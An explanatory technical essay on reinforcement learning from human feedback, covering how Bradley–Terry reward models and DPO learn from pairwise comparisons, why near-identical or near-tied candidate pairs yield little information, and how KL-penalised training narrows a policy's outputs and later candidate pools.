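# Why pairwise human feedback fails when sampled candidates lack diversity

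## How a reward is learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. In its most common form, an annotator compares two outputs and records which is better. Developers collect thousands or even millions of these records, fit a model that predicts people's choices, and then train the AI system to produce outputs that this model scores highly.

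Sometimes the two outputs are almost the same. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT showed him two answers to one question and asked which he preferred. The answers came from different test versions of the model and were very close in content. A paid annotator with hundreds of pairs still to judge and no option to mark a tie would have to pick one anyway.

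The annotator's label is noisy, since on another day she might well have chosen the other answer. It also probably reflects something other than what she values in an answer, such as an opening phrase, a bulleted list, or the answer's place on the screen.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, measured the noise in human comparisons on a small scale. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They picked the same answer in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called it much better, and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it only slightly better. The samples are tiny, and a second verdict of "about the same" counted as inconsistent. But the study selected pairs with substantial differences, so judgments of near-identical answers would presumably be less consistent.

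Random labeling errors cancel out with enough labels, but errors that lean in one direction do not. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that people who lack an opinion will still give one when asked, and that their answers can depend on surface wording or the order of presentation. A model trained on many such answers will learn the bias as if it were a preference. The researchers do expect people's preferences to be stable when one answer is clearly better.

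### The training loop

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as three steps that developers repeat: collect feedback, fit a reward model, and optimise the policy.

1. Developers take a prompt. For a chatbot this is a user's request; for a robot it is a task.
2. The policy, meaning the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs, generates several outputs for that prompt. Each one is a candidate, and together they make up the candidate pool.
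3. An annotator compares two candidates from the pool. The record of which is better is a comparison label.
4. Developers train a reward model on the labels. It takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the reward.
5. They train the policy, by reinforcement learning, to produce outputs that get high rewards.
6. The new policy generates new candidates, and the round starts again.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues ran all of these steps at once in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Simulated robots and Atari players kept acting while contractors compared clips of one or two seconds, taking three to five seconds per comparison, and the reward model updated in the background. The rounds are slower for language models. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's team collected more than a million labels in weekly batches and drew fresh pairs from the latest version of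 the model before each new round of tuning. By 2026, RLHF was one part of a longer process. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) places it between supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

Annotators sometimes rank several answers at once instead of comparing two. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI asked annotators to rank between four and nine answers per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Pairs that share answers are highly correlated, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass when the team shuffled them into the data as if they were independent. The annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports only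 about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers.

Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good and trained on each tie as a fifty-fifty preference. They considered ties informative as long as they were not too common. OpenAI's annotators could also mark ties, but the team dropped them before training. Anthropic kept only comparisons where the annotator chose something stronger than the weakest available preference. So neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's reward model was trained on pairs labeled as equally good.

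### From choices to a score

To get numbers out of choices, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one output a function of the difference between the two rewards. For a prompt x and candidates A and B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference r(x, A) − r(x, B) is the reward gap. When the gap is 0, the annotator is equally likely to prefer A or B. With a gap of 1 she prefers A about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3 about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

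Training runs the formula backwards. The reward model starts with poor guesses for r, and for each label in which the annotator chose A, developers adjust it to reduce

loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

The loss is small when the model scores A well above B and large when it ranks them in the wrong order. Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change the loss, as Lambert points out, so the labels determine only the differences between rewards. Five excellent answers can produce the same labels as five terrible ones.

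The basic loss also doesn't account for how sure the annotator was. If the model currently scores two answers equally, a click on A pushes their scores apart by the same amount whether the annotator was certain or barely had a preference. Developers have tried to reduce this problem. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, however large the gap between the scores. Meta's team asked annotators how strongly they preferred their choice, on four levels from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure", and changed the loss to require a wider margin between the scores when the preference was stronger.

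When the reward model is ready, the policy trains against it under a restraint known as the KL penalty. The policy maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ is a reference model (usually the policy as it stood before this stage), and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A larger β holds the policy closer to where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among the kinds of output on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

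The same paper introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the best policy under the KL penalty has a known form, and rearrange it so that the reward of an answer equals β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two answers to one prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

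loss = −log σ(β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)])

Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the push is stronger when the policy currently ranks the two in the wrong order. DPO avoids training a separate reward model, but it depends just as much on which two answers are compared. If both answers begin with the same forty words, the terms for those words cancel exactly, so the label provides a training signal only for the words that follow.

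### Why comparisons, and why from one policy

Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give than scores in some domains, and no less useful for learning. People also use scoring scales differently from one another. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, individual annotators' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81%. Annotators in the study agreed more closely on rankings derived from comparisons than on rankings derived from scores.

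*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) collected numerical judgments of value and trained on them directly. The reward differences it recovered had a mean squared error 55.92% lower than those recovered from comparisons with Bradley–Terry. This suggests that people can judge how much better one answer is than another, which a bare comparison doesn't record. Standard practice is still to compare, and the choice of candidates matters so much because a comparison, unlike a score for a single answer, is only as informative as the pair allows.

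Most pairs come from one policy or closely related ones, mainly because the reward model will have to score that policy's outputs. Meta's team warned that the reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly as the policy changes, unless it is trained on fresh samples. Lambert calls such data "on-policy", loosely meaning that it comes from the current family of models. He concedes that the case for using it is not well documented, even though the major developers act as if it helps.

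Another reason is that if answer A always comes from one model and answer B from another, a learner can do well by recognising each model's style. *DCRM* (2025), a paper on measuring the quality of pairs, describes datasets that make this easy because the answer from the "stronger" model wins automatically. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, with two fixed models as sources, stylistic features alone could in some settings separate chosen from rejected answers almost perfectly, and that DPO on such data did worse. *More is Less* (2025) reports a similar result for safety training, with the best outcomes where chosen and rejected answers were moderately easy to tell apart.

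The responses being compared still don't have to come from a single model. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* found that using responses from more than two models helped most of the models tested, plausibly because no single style then identifies the preferred response. Anthropic showed its crowdworkers responses from either one model or two. Meta's team sampled from two variants of its model at varying temperatures (a setting that controls how random the word choice is) to get more variety. A single policy tends to repeat itself, and training strengthens this tendency.

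### What "lack of diversity" can mean

When people say that candidates lack diversity, they may be referring to the texts, their rewards, or the pool as a whole. A pool can lack diversity in one of these respects but not in the others.

Two answers to a question about cleaning a drain might be nearly identical, except that one ends "It is safe to mix bleach and vinegar" and the other ends "It is unsafe to mix bleach and vinegar". The mixture gives off chlorine gas, and an annotator who knows this will always choose the warning. Because only one word differs, the reward model can attribute the preference only to that word. *RM-Bench* (2024), a test set for reward models, opens with a similar pair, one word apart and completely different in meaning. It uses one language model to write both the good answers and the bad ones, which contain subtle errors, so that a reward model cannot pass by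 recognising the style of a particular writer. Similar wording is therefore not a defect in itself, and may even help if the annotator notices the word that matters.

Two candidates can have similar rewards even when their texts look different. Suppose one explains how to poach an egg in a paragraph and another gives the same steps as a numbered list. RM-Bench has similar material. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), each answer comes in a short version, a detailed plain version and a detailed version with headings and lists. Two versions of one answer would differ in almost every line but hardly at all in substance. Unless the annotator really cares about layout, the pair is a near-tie, meaning the reward gap is so small that the label is close to a coin flip. Such a pair is arguably worse than two near copies, because the reward model could learn to reward any of dozens of visible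 differences that don't make the answer better.

Meta's reward models agreed with annotators less often on near-ties. The safety model agreed with them on 94.3% of the safety test pairs they had marked "significantly better", but on 55.3% of those marked "negligibly better/unsure". The helpfulness model's figures on its own test set were 80.7% and 54.7%. Part of the drop must come from the annotators, who agreed less with one another on similar pairs. Near-ties also occur between good answers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accuracy fell on pairs in which both answers scored highly, partly because two good answers tend to have similar scores. As the policy improves, it will produce more of these pairs.

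The remaining problem is lack of coverage, meaning that the labelled pairs include too little of the range of possible outputs. It can't be seen in any single pair. For example, a user writes that her tooth hurts and asks which painkiller to take, and every candidate names a drug. The candidates differ in drug, dose and tone, some are plainly better than others, and annotators label them reliably. But no candidate asks whether she takes any other medicine, so no label records how people would judge an answer that did. Lambert observes that a model can still learn from a pool in which every answer is wrong, because the labels show which are less wrong. But those labels only compare answers in the pool, so the reward model has to extrapolate to score an answer that asks about her other medicines.

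## How much a single comparison can teach

An annotator's choice between two nearly equal answers is the hardest label to predict, but that doesn't make it the most informative about what people want. A coin toss is just as unpredictable and reveals nothing about their preferences. So although information theory usually treats an unpredictable message as an informative one, this isn't enough to make near-ties the best pairs to label.

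A label can be hard to predict because developers don't know what the annotator wants, or because she has no real preference between the two outputs. Collecting more labels reduces only the first kind of uncertainty.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that must learn how fast its user wants it to move. The best speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. A correct choice between 4.9 and 5.1 would rule out half of the possible speeds, but she can't see the difference between the two movements, so her answer is a guess.

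### Expected information gain

Entropy is the standard measure of unpredictability. If the annotator prefers A with probability p, the entropy of her label is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This comes to 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The expected information gain of a comparison is the label's entropy minus the entropy that would remain if developers knew the reward:

information gain = H(label) − average over r of H(label | r)

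To get the average, developers calculate how unpredictable the label would be under each reward function they still consider possible, giving likelier functions more weight. Subtracting this average from the label's overall unpredictability gives the expected fall in uncertainty about the reward function. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) calculates this quantity from the labels because a label has only two possible values, whereas the uncertainty over a whole reward function is usually intractable.

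*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the subtraction with a game of 20 Questions about a famous person. The answer to whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has an entropy of 0.89 bits, but 0.88 bits would remain even if the player knew who the person was, so the question provides an expected 0.01 bits of information about their identity. The answer to whether the person is European has an entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain, so that question provides an expected 0.80 bits.

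Two identical outputs have a reward gap of 0 under every possible reward function. The label's entropy is 1 bit whether or not developers know the reward, so the information gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) gives the same result from the theory of experimental design. Bıyık and colleagues proved that volume removal, a popular rule for choosing which robot movements to compare, nonetheless gives its highest possible score to a pair of identical movements.

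Near-ties between similar outputs are almost as bad. Suppose developers think two reward functions are equally likely, and the functions disagree about which of two outputs is better. If both functions give a reward gap of 3, but in opposite directions, the label has 1 bit of entropy. About 0.28 bits would remain once developers knew which function was correct, so the label provides about 0.72 bits of information. If the gap is only 0.1, the label still has 1 bit of entropy, but about 0.998 bits would remain. The label then provides about 0.002 bits, some 400 times less.

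*RewardUQ* (2026) uses the terms epistemic uncertainty for gaps in the model's knowledge and aleatoric uncertainty for randomness in the data. Several rules for choosing pairs use information gain, which counts only epistemic uncertainty (also called model uncertainty).

### The Fisher information of one label

Information gain depends on everything developers already believe about the reward. Fisher information is a simpler measure of how precisely a label lets developers estimate the reward near its true value. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) apply it to reward models in *Reviving The Classics*, starting with a linear reward r = w · φ. Here φ is a list of an output's features, which are numbers such as its length or its number of examples, and w is the list of weights, one per feature, that developers want to estimate.

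Let d be A's features minus B's features, and let w be the reward weights. The reward gap is then w · d, and under Bradley–Terry the annotator prefers A with probability p = σ(w · d). The Fisher information that one comparison gives about w is therefore p(1 − p)ddᵀ.

1. Let y be 1 if the annotator chooses A and 0 if she chooses B. The log-probability of her choice is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).
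2. Differentiate this with respect to w. The derivative of p is p(1 − p)d, and most of the terms cancel to leave a slope of (y − p)d.
3. Multiply the slope by its own transpose and average over the two possible choices. The average of (y − p)² is the variance of the label, p(1 − p), so

Fisher information = p(1 − p) · d dᵀ

The outer product d dᵀ is a table of each feature difference multiplied by itself and by every other, and it grows as the outputs become less alike. The variance p(1 − p) is highest, at 0.25, when the annotator is equally likely to choose either output. Information from independent labels adds up, and with enough labels the inverse of the total approximates the variance of the estimated weights.

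With a single feature whose true weight is 1, the formula reduces to d²p(1 − p), and the feature gap d equals the reward gap.

| Gap | Better output wins | p(1 − p) | Information | Labels needed to match one at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.249 | 0.0025 | 176 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.235 | 0.059 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 0.20 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 0.42 | 1.05 |
| 2.4 (peak) | 91.7% | 0.076 | 0.44 | 1 |
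| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 0.17 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 0.005 | 97 |

When the gap is small, the labels are mostly noise. The variance hardly changes between a gap of 0.1 and a gap of 0.5, but the squared gap grows 25-fold, and the information grows with it. After 100 labels at a gap of 0.1, the estimated weight has a standard error of about 2. Since the true weight is 1, developers couldn't tell whether people like or dislike the feature. With 100 labels at a gap of 2, the standard error is about 0.15.

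When the gap between two candidates is large, the label is almost certain in advance. Shen and colleagues compare this to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which shows little about how good either player is. If developers collected 100 labels at a gap of 10, there would be a 99.5% chance that all of them agreed. If they did, the best-fitting weight would be infinite, because every increase in the weight makes unanimous labels slightly more probable.

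Transport researchers worked out which comparisons are most informative long before anyone trained chatbots on human comparisons. They ask travellers to choose between, say, a cheap slow journey and a fast expensive one, and use the choices to estimate what people will pay to save time. In *Anything You Can Do, We Can Do Better*, Toner, Grant-Muller and colleagues set the derivative of the variance to zero and found that, with one feature, the most informative question satisfies d(2p − 1) = 2, where d is the gap between the options and p is the probability of choosing the better one. This holds at a gap of 2.399, where people choose the better option about 92% of the time. Practitioners had generally believed that the most informative questions were the difficult ones, near 50/50.

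Developers can't set the reward gap to 2.4 without already knowing the reward. Clark and Toner (1997), in *Application of Advanced Stated Preference Design Methodology*, acknowledge this drawback and suggest taking an initial guess at the reward from a pilot or an earlier survey. Even a guess that is off by a factor of two is useful. If developers choose a feature gap of 2.4 because they think the weight is 1, and it is really 2 or 0.5, they still get roughly half of the information the best gap would have given.

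### Near-ties between very different outputs

The example has only one feature. When there are several, two outputs can have almost equal rewards either because they are alike or because their differences happen to cancel out.

Suppose answer A has three more units of detail than B and three fewer units of brevity, and both features have a weight of 1. The reward gap is 0, so A and B are equally likely to be chosen. But the feature difference d is large, at (3, −3), and p(1 − p) is at its maximum of 0.25. If developers knew one weight, the information about the other would be 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, about five times the peak in the table.

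This is compatible with the result for information gain. Before collecting any labels, developers don't know how people trade detail against brevity. Most of the trade-offs they consider possible would make one answer a clear favourite, so an even split over many labels lets them rule those trade-offs out. A single label is still random when people are evenly split, and it can push the estimated weights on detail and brevity the wrong way. An even split also reveals only that the two weights are equal, since weights of 1 and 1 would produce the same labels as weights of 5 and 5.

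A near-tie provides almost no information when the two outputs have nearly the same features. A uniform candidate pool produces many such pairs. Shen and colleagues conclude that a good set of comparisons should cover a wide range of feature differences while keeping reward differences moderate.

### Which is better, and by how much

Fisher information measures how precisely developers can estimate the size of a preference. They may only need its sign, meaning which output is better, and the number of comparisons that requires is easier to picture.

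Suppose developers show the same pair to many annotators and take a majority vote. If the better output wins each vote with probability p, the number of votes needed to be right with 95% probability is roughly

n ≈ 1.645² · p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

At a gap of 0.1, a single vote favors the better candidate with probability 0.525, and it takes about 1,100 votes to identify that candidate reliably. Halving the gap to 0.05 roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. At a gap of 2, the majority of three votes is right 96% of the time, and at a gap of 10 a single vote is almost always right. A label on a very large gap therefore reliably shows which candidate is preferred, but gives almost no information about how strong the preference is.

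Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, build on this distinction. Developers who estimate that a reward gap lies between 2 and 12 already know which output is better, even though the estimate is very imprecise. A much more precise estimate, between −0.1 and 0.3, still leaves the order unclear. Zhao and Jun want to order every pair in a dataset correctly, so they stop labeling pairs whose order is clear and concentrate on the ambiguous ones. They describe near-ties as the informative pairs to query, which seems to contradict the calculations above.

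Much of the disagreement is about the goal. If every pair has to end up in the right order, near-ties need the most labels, and each of those labels still provides little information. In one example from Zhao and Jun's theory, every pair has a gap of 1 except one, which has a small gap ε. Ordering that pair correctly takes a number of labels proportional to 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Those labels may not be worth collecting, since misordering a near-tie loses very little reward by definition. Zhao and Jun would reply that a reward model should capture fine distinctions as well as pick winners.

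The pairs in that example also have no features in common, so developers learn nothing about one pair from labels on another. Outputs usually do share features, and then developers can work out the order of two close outputs without labeling that pair. In the earlier example of a single feature with a weight of 1, three labels at a gap of 2 show with 96% probability that people like the feature, which also settles the order of any two outputs that differ by 0.1. Labeling the close pair directly would take about 1,100 labels. But to save those labels, developers need a pair of candidates that are 2 apart.

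Whether the size of a reward difference matters depends on how developers use the reward model. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that a model only needs to put outputs in the right order to pick the best of several samples. Size does matter when training under a KL penalty, because the policy trades reward against distance from the reference model, so doubling all the rewards would change the result.

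Learning the size of the reward gap between two outputs also depends on annotators being inconsistent. If they always chose the better output, a gap of 0.1 and a gap of 10 would produce identical labels. Developers infer that a gap is moderate because people sometimes choose the worse output. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove that the usual model, which sums the rewards along a stretch of behaviour, can fail to identify the reward when preferences contain no noise.

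For large gaps, an annotator's response time can supply some of the missing information. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. Their choices don't distinguish mild from strong dislike, but people tend to decide faster when they feel strongly. In the study's simulations, adding response times improved estimates for strong preferences and made little difference for weak ones.

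### Traits that both outputs share

In principle, enough labels can make up for a small difference between two outputs, but no number of labels will reveal the value of a trait that both outputs share.

In the toothache example, suppose one feature t records whether an answer asks about the user's other medicines. It is 1 if the answer asks and 0 if it doesn't, and its weight is w_t. The reward gap between two answers is

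w_t(t_A − t_B) + the contribution of all other features

If both answers include the question, or neither does, t_A − t_B is 0, so the annotator's choice probabilities are the same whether w_t is 5, 0 or −5. The row and column for this feature in the Fisher information matrix are therefore all zeros, and they remain zero when summed over a million such labels.

Statisticians can still compute an estimate by adding a prior, which is an assumption about the likely size of the weights before any labels are collected. The estimate of w_t then equals whatever the prior assumed. A neural reward model also has to extrapolate, and the policy may later exploit the resulting score.

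Using more varied prompts doesn't solve the problem if the answers to each prompt are still alike. Suppose both answers to every headache prompt include a question about other medicines, and neither answer to any toothache prompt does. The dataset contains plenty of answers with and without the trait, but t_A − t_B is 0 in every pair.

The trait's value may also depend on the rest of the answer. Asking about other medicines is presumably more valuable if the answer recommends a strong drug. Developers could learn how asking changes people's preference between strong and weak drugs by comparing pairs in which both answers ask with pairs in which neither does. They still couldn't learn how much people value asking when the drug is weak.

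When two answers differ in the trait, a few votes are enough to learn which one people prefer. If asking adds 2 units of reward and the answers are otherwise equal, the majority of three votes will favor the answer that asks with 96% probability. Developers could also compare answers to different prompts. Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt, although an annotator may struggle to say whether a good answer about toothache is better than a good answer about tax.

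### When the assumptions fail

All of the numbers above assume that Bradley–Terry describes how people choose and that developers know the relevant features.

People sometimes misread things or click the wrong button, but Bradley–Terry implies that they almost never make mistakes when the gap is large. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assume, the most informative gap moves from 2.4 to about 2, and the peak information drops from 0.44 to 0.27. At a gap of 10, the information falls more than a thousandfold, because a rare vote for the worse output is now probably a mistake.

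Toner and colleagues tested their theory on staff at the University of Leeds in 1996, using choices between parking options that differed in price, walking time and time spent searching for a space. One group of 121 people answered a conventional questionnaire. Another 152 answered a version with wider gaps, which in theory should have improved precision about as much as quadrupling the sample size. After adjustment for the number of respondents, the ratio of each estimated weight to its standard error was higher in the second group by 24% for searching, 47% for walking and only 4% for price. The theory had predicted 100%, 106% and 48%.

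The weights from the wider gaps were also much smaller, and the model fitted the answers less well, which suggests people answered more erratically. The researchers thought some options might have been so extreme that respondents didn't take them seriously. Wider gaps helped, but much less than the formula predicted.

Purely random errors mainly waste labels. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which replacing 30% of the outcomes with random choices had little effect on the final ranking when the existing noise was moderate. Errors biased in one direction don't cancel out like this.

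The model also assumes that a single fixed reward underlies all the labels, as *RewardUQ* states explicitly. If half the annotators firmly prefer short answers and the other half firmly prefer long ones, the pooled labels look like a near-tie even though nobody is undecided. Developers who recorded which annotator gave each label could predict most of those labels.

People may also be judging something other than the reward developers intend. Knox and colleagues compare two clips that each take two steps, with a reward of -1 per step. Their summed rewards are equal, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each clip equally often. But the steps in one clip are the best available and the steps in the other are all mistakes, and they expect most people to prefer the competent one. In human preferences they collected for a simple grid game, summed reward predicted choices less well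 than a model based on how far behaviour falls short of the best possible. Two clips with equal summed reward can therefore still make an informative comparison if people judge them by this shortfall.

A more practical difficulty is that each answer in reward modelling typically appears in only one comparison, so a label is useful only if the model can generalize from it to other answers with similar features. Sun and colleagues note that estimating a separate score for every output, without using features, works for public chatbot leaderboards, but one of these used 1.7 million comparisons to rank only 130 models.

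Shen and colleagues take their features from the reward model's last layer, and acknowledge that the method relies on those features being informative. If the model represents the "safe" and "unsafe" versions of the drain-cleaning answer almost identically, the formula will give a label a value near zero, even though the label would correct a dangerous error.

The cancellation of shared traits depends much less on these assumptions. Houlsby and colleagues model noise with a bell curve instead of the logistic function, and their probabilities also depend only on the difference between the two rewards. In any such model, whatever a trait adds equally to both outputs has no effect on the labels.

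## Why a trained model's samples grow alike

Developers usually sample both candidates from a model that training has made repetitive. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent random people, and it named more than 10% of them Astrid. Researchers call this mode collapse, where the model puts nearly all its probability on a few kinds of output.

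The training objective causes some of the narrowing and would do so even with a perfect reward model. Annotators' tastes and the example answers used earlier in training add to it.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. Rafailov and colleagues derive it as follows, here for a single prompt:

1. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π/π₀) over outputs drawn from π. The policy therefore maximises the average of r − β log(π/π₀).
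2. Dividing by −β turns this into minimising the average of log(π/π₀) − r/β, which is the same as the average of log[π / (π₀ exp(r/β))].
3. Let Z be the sum of π₀ exp(r/β) over all possible outputs. Then π\* = π₀ exp(r/β) / Z is a proper probability distribution, and the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z.
4. Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of 0 only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π\*.

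In words, the best policy takes each output's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales so that the total is 1. For two outputs A and B, Z cancels:

π\*(A) / π\*(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

The same formula holds for two kinds of answer if all answers of one kind have the same reward.

Suppose half of the model's answers to the user with the toothache name a painkiller straight away before training, and half first ask what other medicines she takes. The reward model scores the direct answers 0.5 higher, which under Bradley–Terry means about 62% of annotators prefer them. With β = 0.1, the odds of a direct answer after training are exp(0.5/0.1) = exp(5), or about 148 to 1. Direct answers rise from 50% to 99.3% of samples. If developers draw two answers at random, the chance of getting one of each kind falls from 50% to about 1.3%.

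The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Odds after training | Share of the favoured kind | Pairs containing both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.05 | 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% | 0.009% |

Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarising. A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, since only the ratio of the two matters. The formula describes the policy that training moves towards, and developers often stop training before reaching it.

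### Majorities and inherited habits

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, treat the formula as a kind of vote. If a share p of annotators prefers one of two outputs, the best policy gives that output a probability proportional to π₀ · p^(1/β). With β = 0.1, each side's share of the vote is raised to the tenth power. If the reference model gives both outputs equal probability, an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001%. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, even a 52/48 split between two synonyms would become 99.97% against 0.03%.

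Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty. Its coefficient, β, controls both how closely the policy follows the reference model and how strongly training rewards variety for its own sake. Developers who lower β to let the policy improve on the reference model therefore also weaken the reward for variety.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising average reward, and that the KL penalty only counteracts it. This seems right. With no penalty, the best policy would always give the top-scoring answer, even if people preferred it by only 51% to 49%. But the two papers don't disagree about the formula, so Slocum and colleagues could accept this argument and still say that the penalty, at the strengths developers use, is a poor way to preserve variety.

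*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that the penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that the best policy gives some probability to every output the reference model could produce, but that probability can be too small to help someone collecting comparisons. In the 80/20 example, developers would have to sample about 500,000 pairs to expect one that contains both outputs.

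The reference model's odds, the other part of the formula, can also make samples alike. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that a bias in the reference model carries over into the trained policy even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion, 70% of people prefer coffee to tea, and the reference model suggests coffee 80% of the time. With β = 1, training multiplies the reference model's odds of 4 to 1 by the preference odds of 7 to 3, so the trained model suggests coffee about 90% of the time. It would match people's preferences only if the reference model had suggested the two drinks equally often. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the policy virtually ignores the minority's choice.

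To see how common such imbalances are, they sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a text's probability shrinks with every added word. If so, the test mainly shows that exact wordings differ in probability, and is much weaker evidence of how often the model produces each kind of answer.

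An imbalance between equally good answers is particularly hard to remove. Their reward gap is 0, so exp(0/β) is 1 for any β, and the trained model keeps the reference model's odds. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, note that this is common when a program marks answers only as right or wrong. If a model solves a problem by algebra nine times as often as by drawing a diagram, and both methods work, rewarding correct answers leaves the ratio at nine to one. They conclude that the objective itself causes collapse and that a better optimiser wouldn't prevent it.

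### A preference for familiar text

Equally good answers keep their original odds only if annotators really score them equally. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they don't, because people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They model the reward as

r = true quality + α · log π₀ + noise

where log π₀ measures how typical the text is for the reference model and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

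π\* ∝ π₀^(1 + α/β) · exp(true quality / β)

Any positive α widens the reference model's odds between equally good kinds of answer. If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, so odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1. The effect resembles sampling at a lower temperature, but it is built into the model's weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and measured each answer's per-token probability under two models without alignment training. Raters found the more probable answers more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5 Base.

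The association looks solid, but it is less clear that it reflects a bias. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and a clear explanation may well be more predictable than a muddled one. The estimates are also better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. They come from average probabilities per token, so they can't be used directly in the formula, which uses the probability of the whole answer.

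### From one round to the next

Developers use the trained policy to generate the next round of candidates, so its narrowness affects the next reward model too.

In the toothache example, suppose developers label 1,000 pairs before training and another 1,000 afterwards. In the first batch, about 500 pairs contain both a direct answer and one that asks about other medicines, which is enough to estimate the reward gap of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.09. In the second, only about 13 pairs contain both kinds, so the standard error is about 0.57. If developers had only those 13 labels, there would be an 18% chance that most of them favoured the wrong kind of answer.

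The worst case is an early mistake. Suppose people prefer answers that ask about other medicines, but the first reward model got this wrong. The policy stops producing such answers, so annotators rarely see one or provide the labels that would correct the reward model. The remaining pairs contain only direct answers, and the new reward model gets better at telling them apart.

Anthropic's team raised this concern early on in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, noting that RLHF tends to make a policy's outputs less random, which would limit the variety of data collected from it. They partly addressed this by showing crowdworkers several snapshots of the model at once, from different points in training and different rounds. They also mixed new comparisons with old ones, so each new reward model also trained on the earlier, more varied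 pairs.

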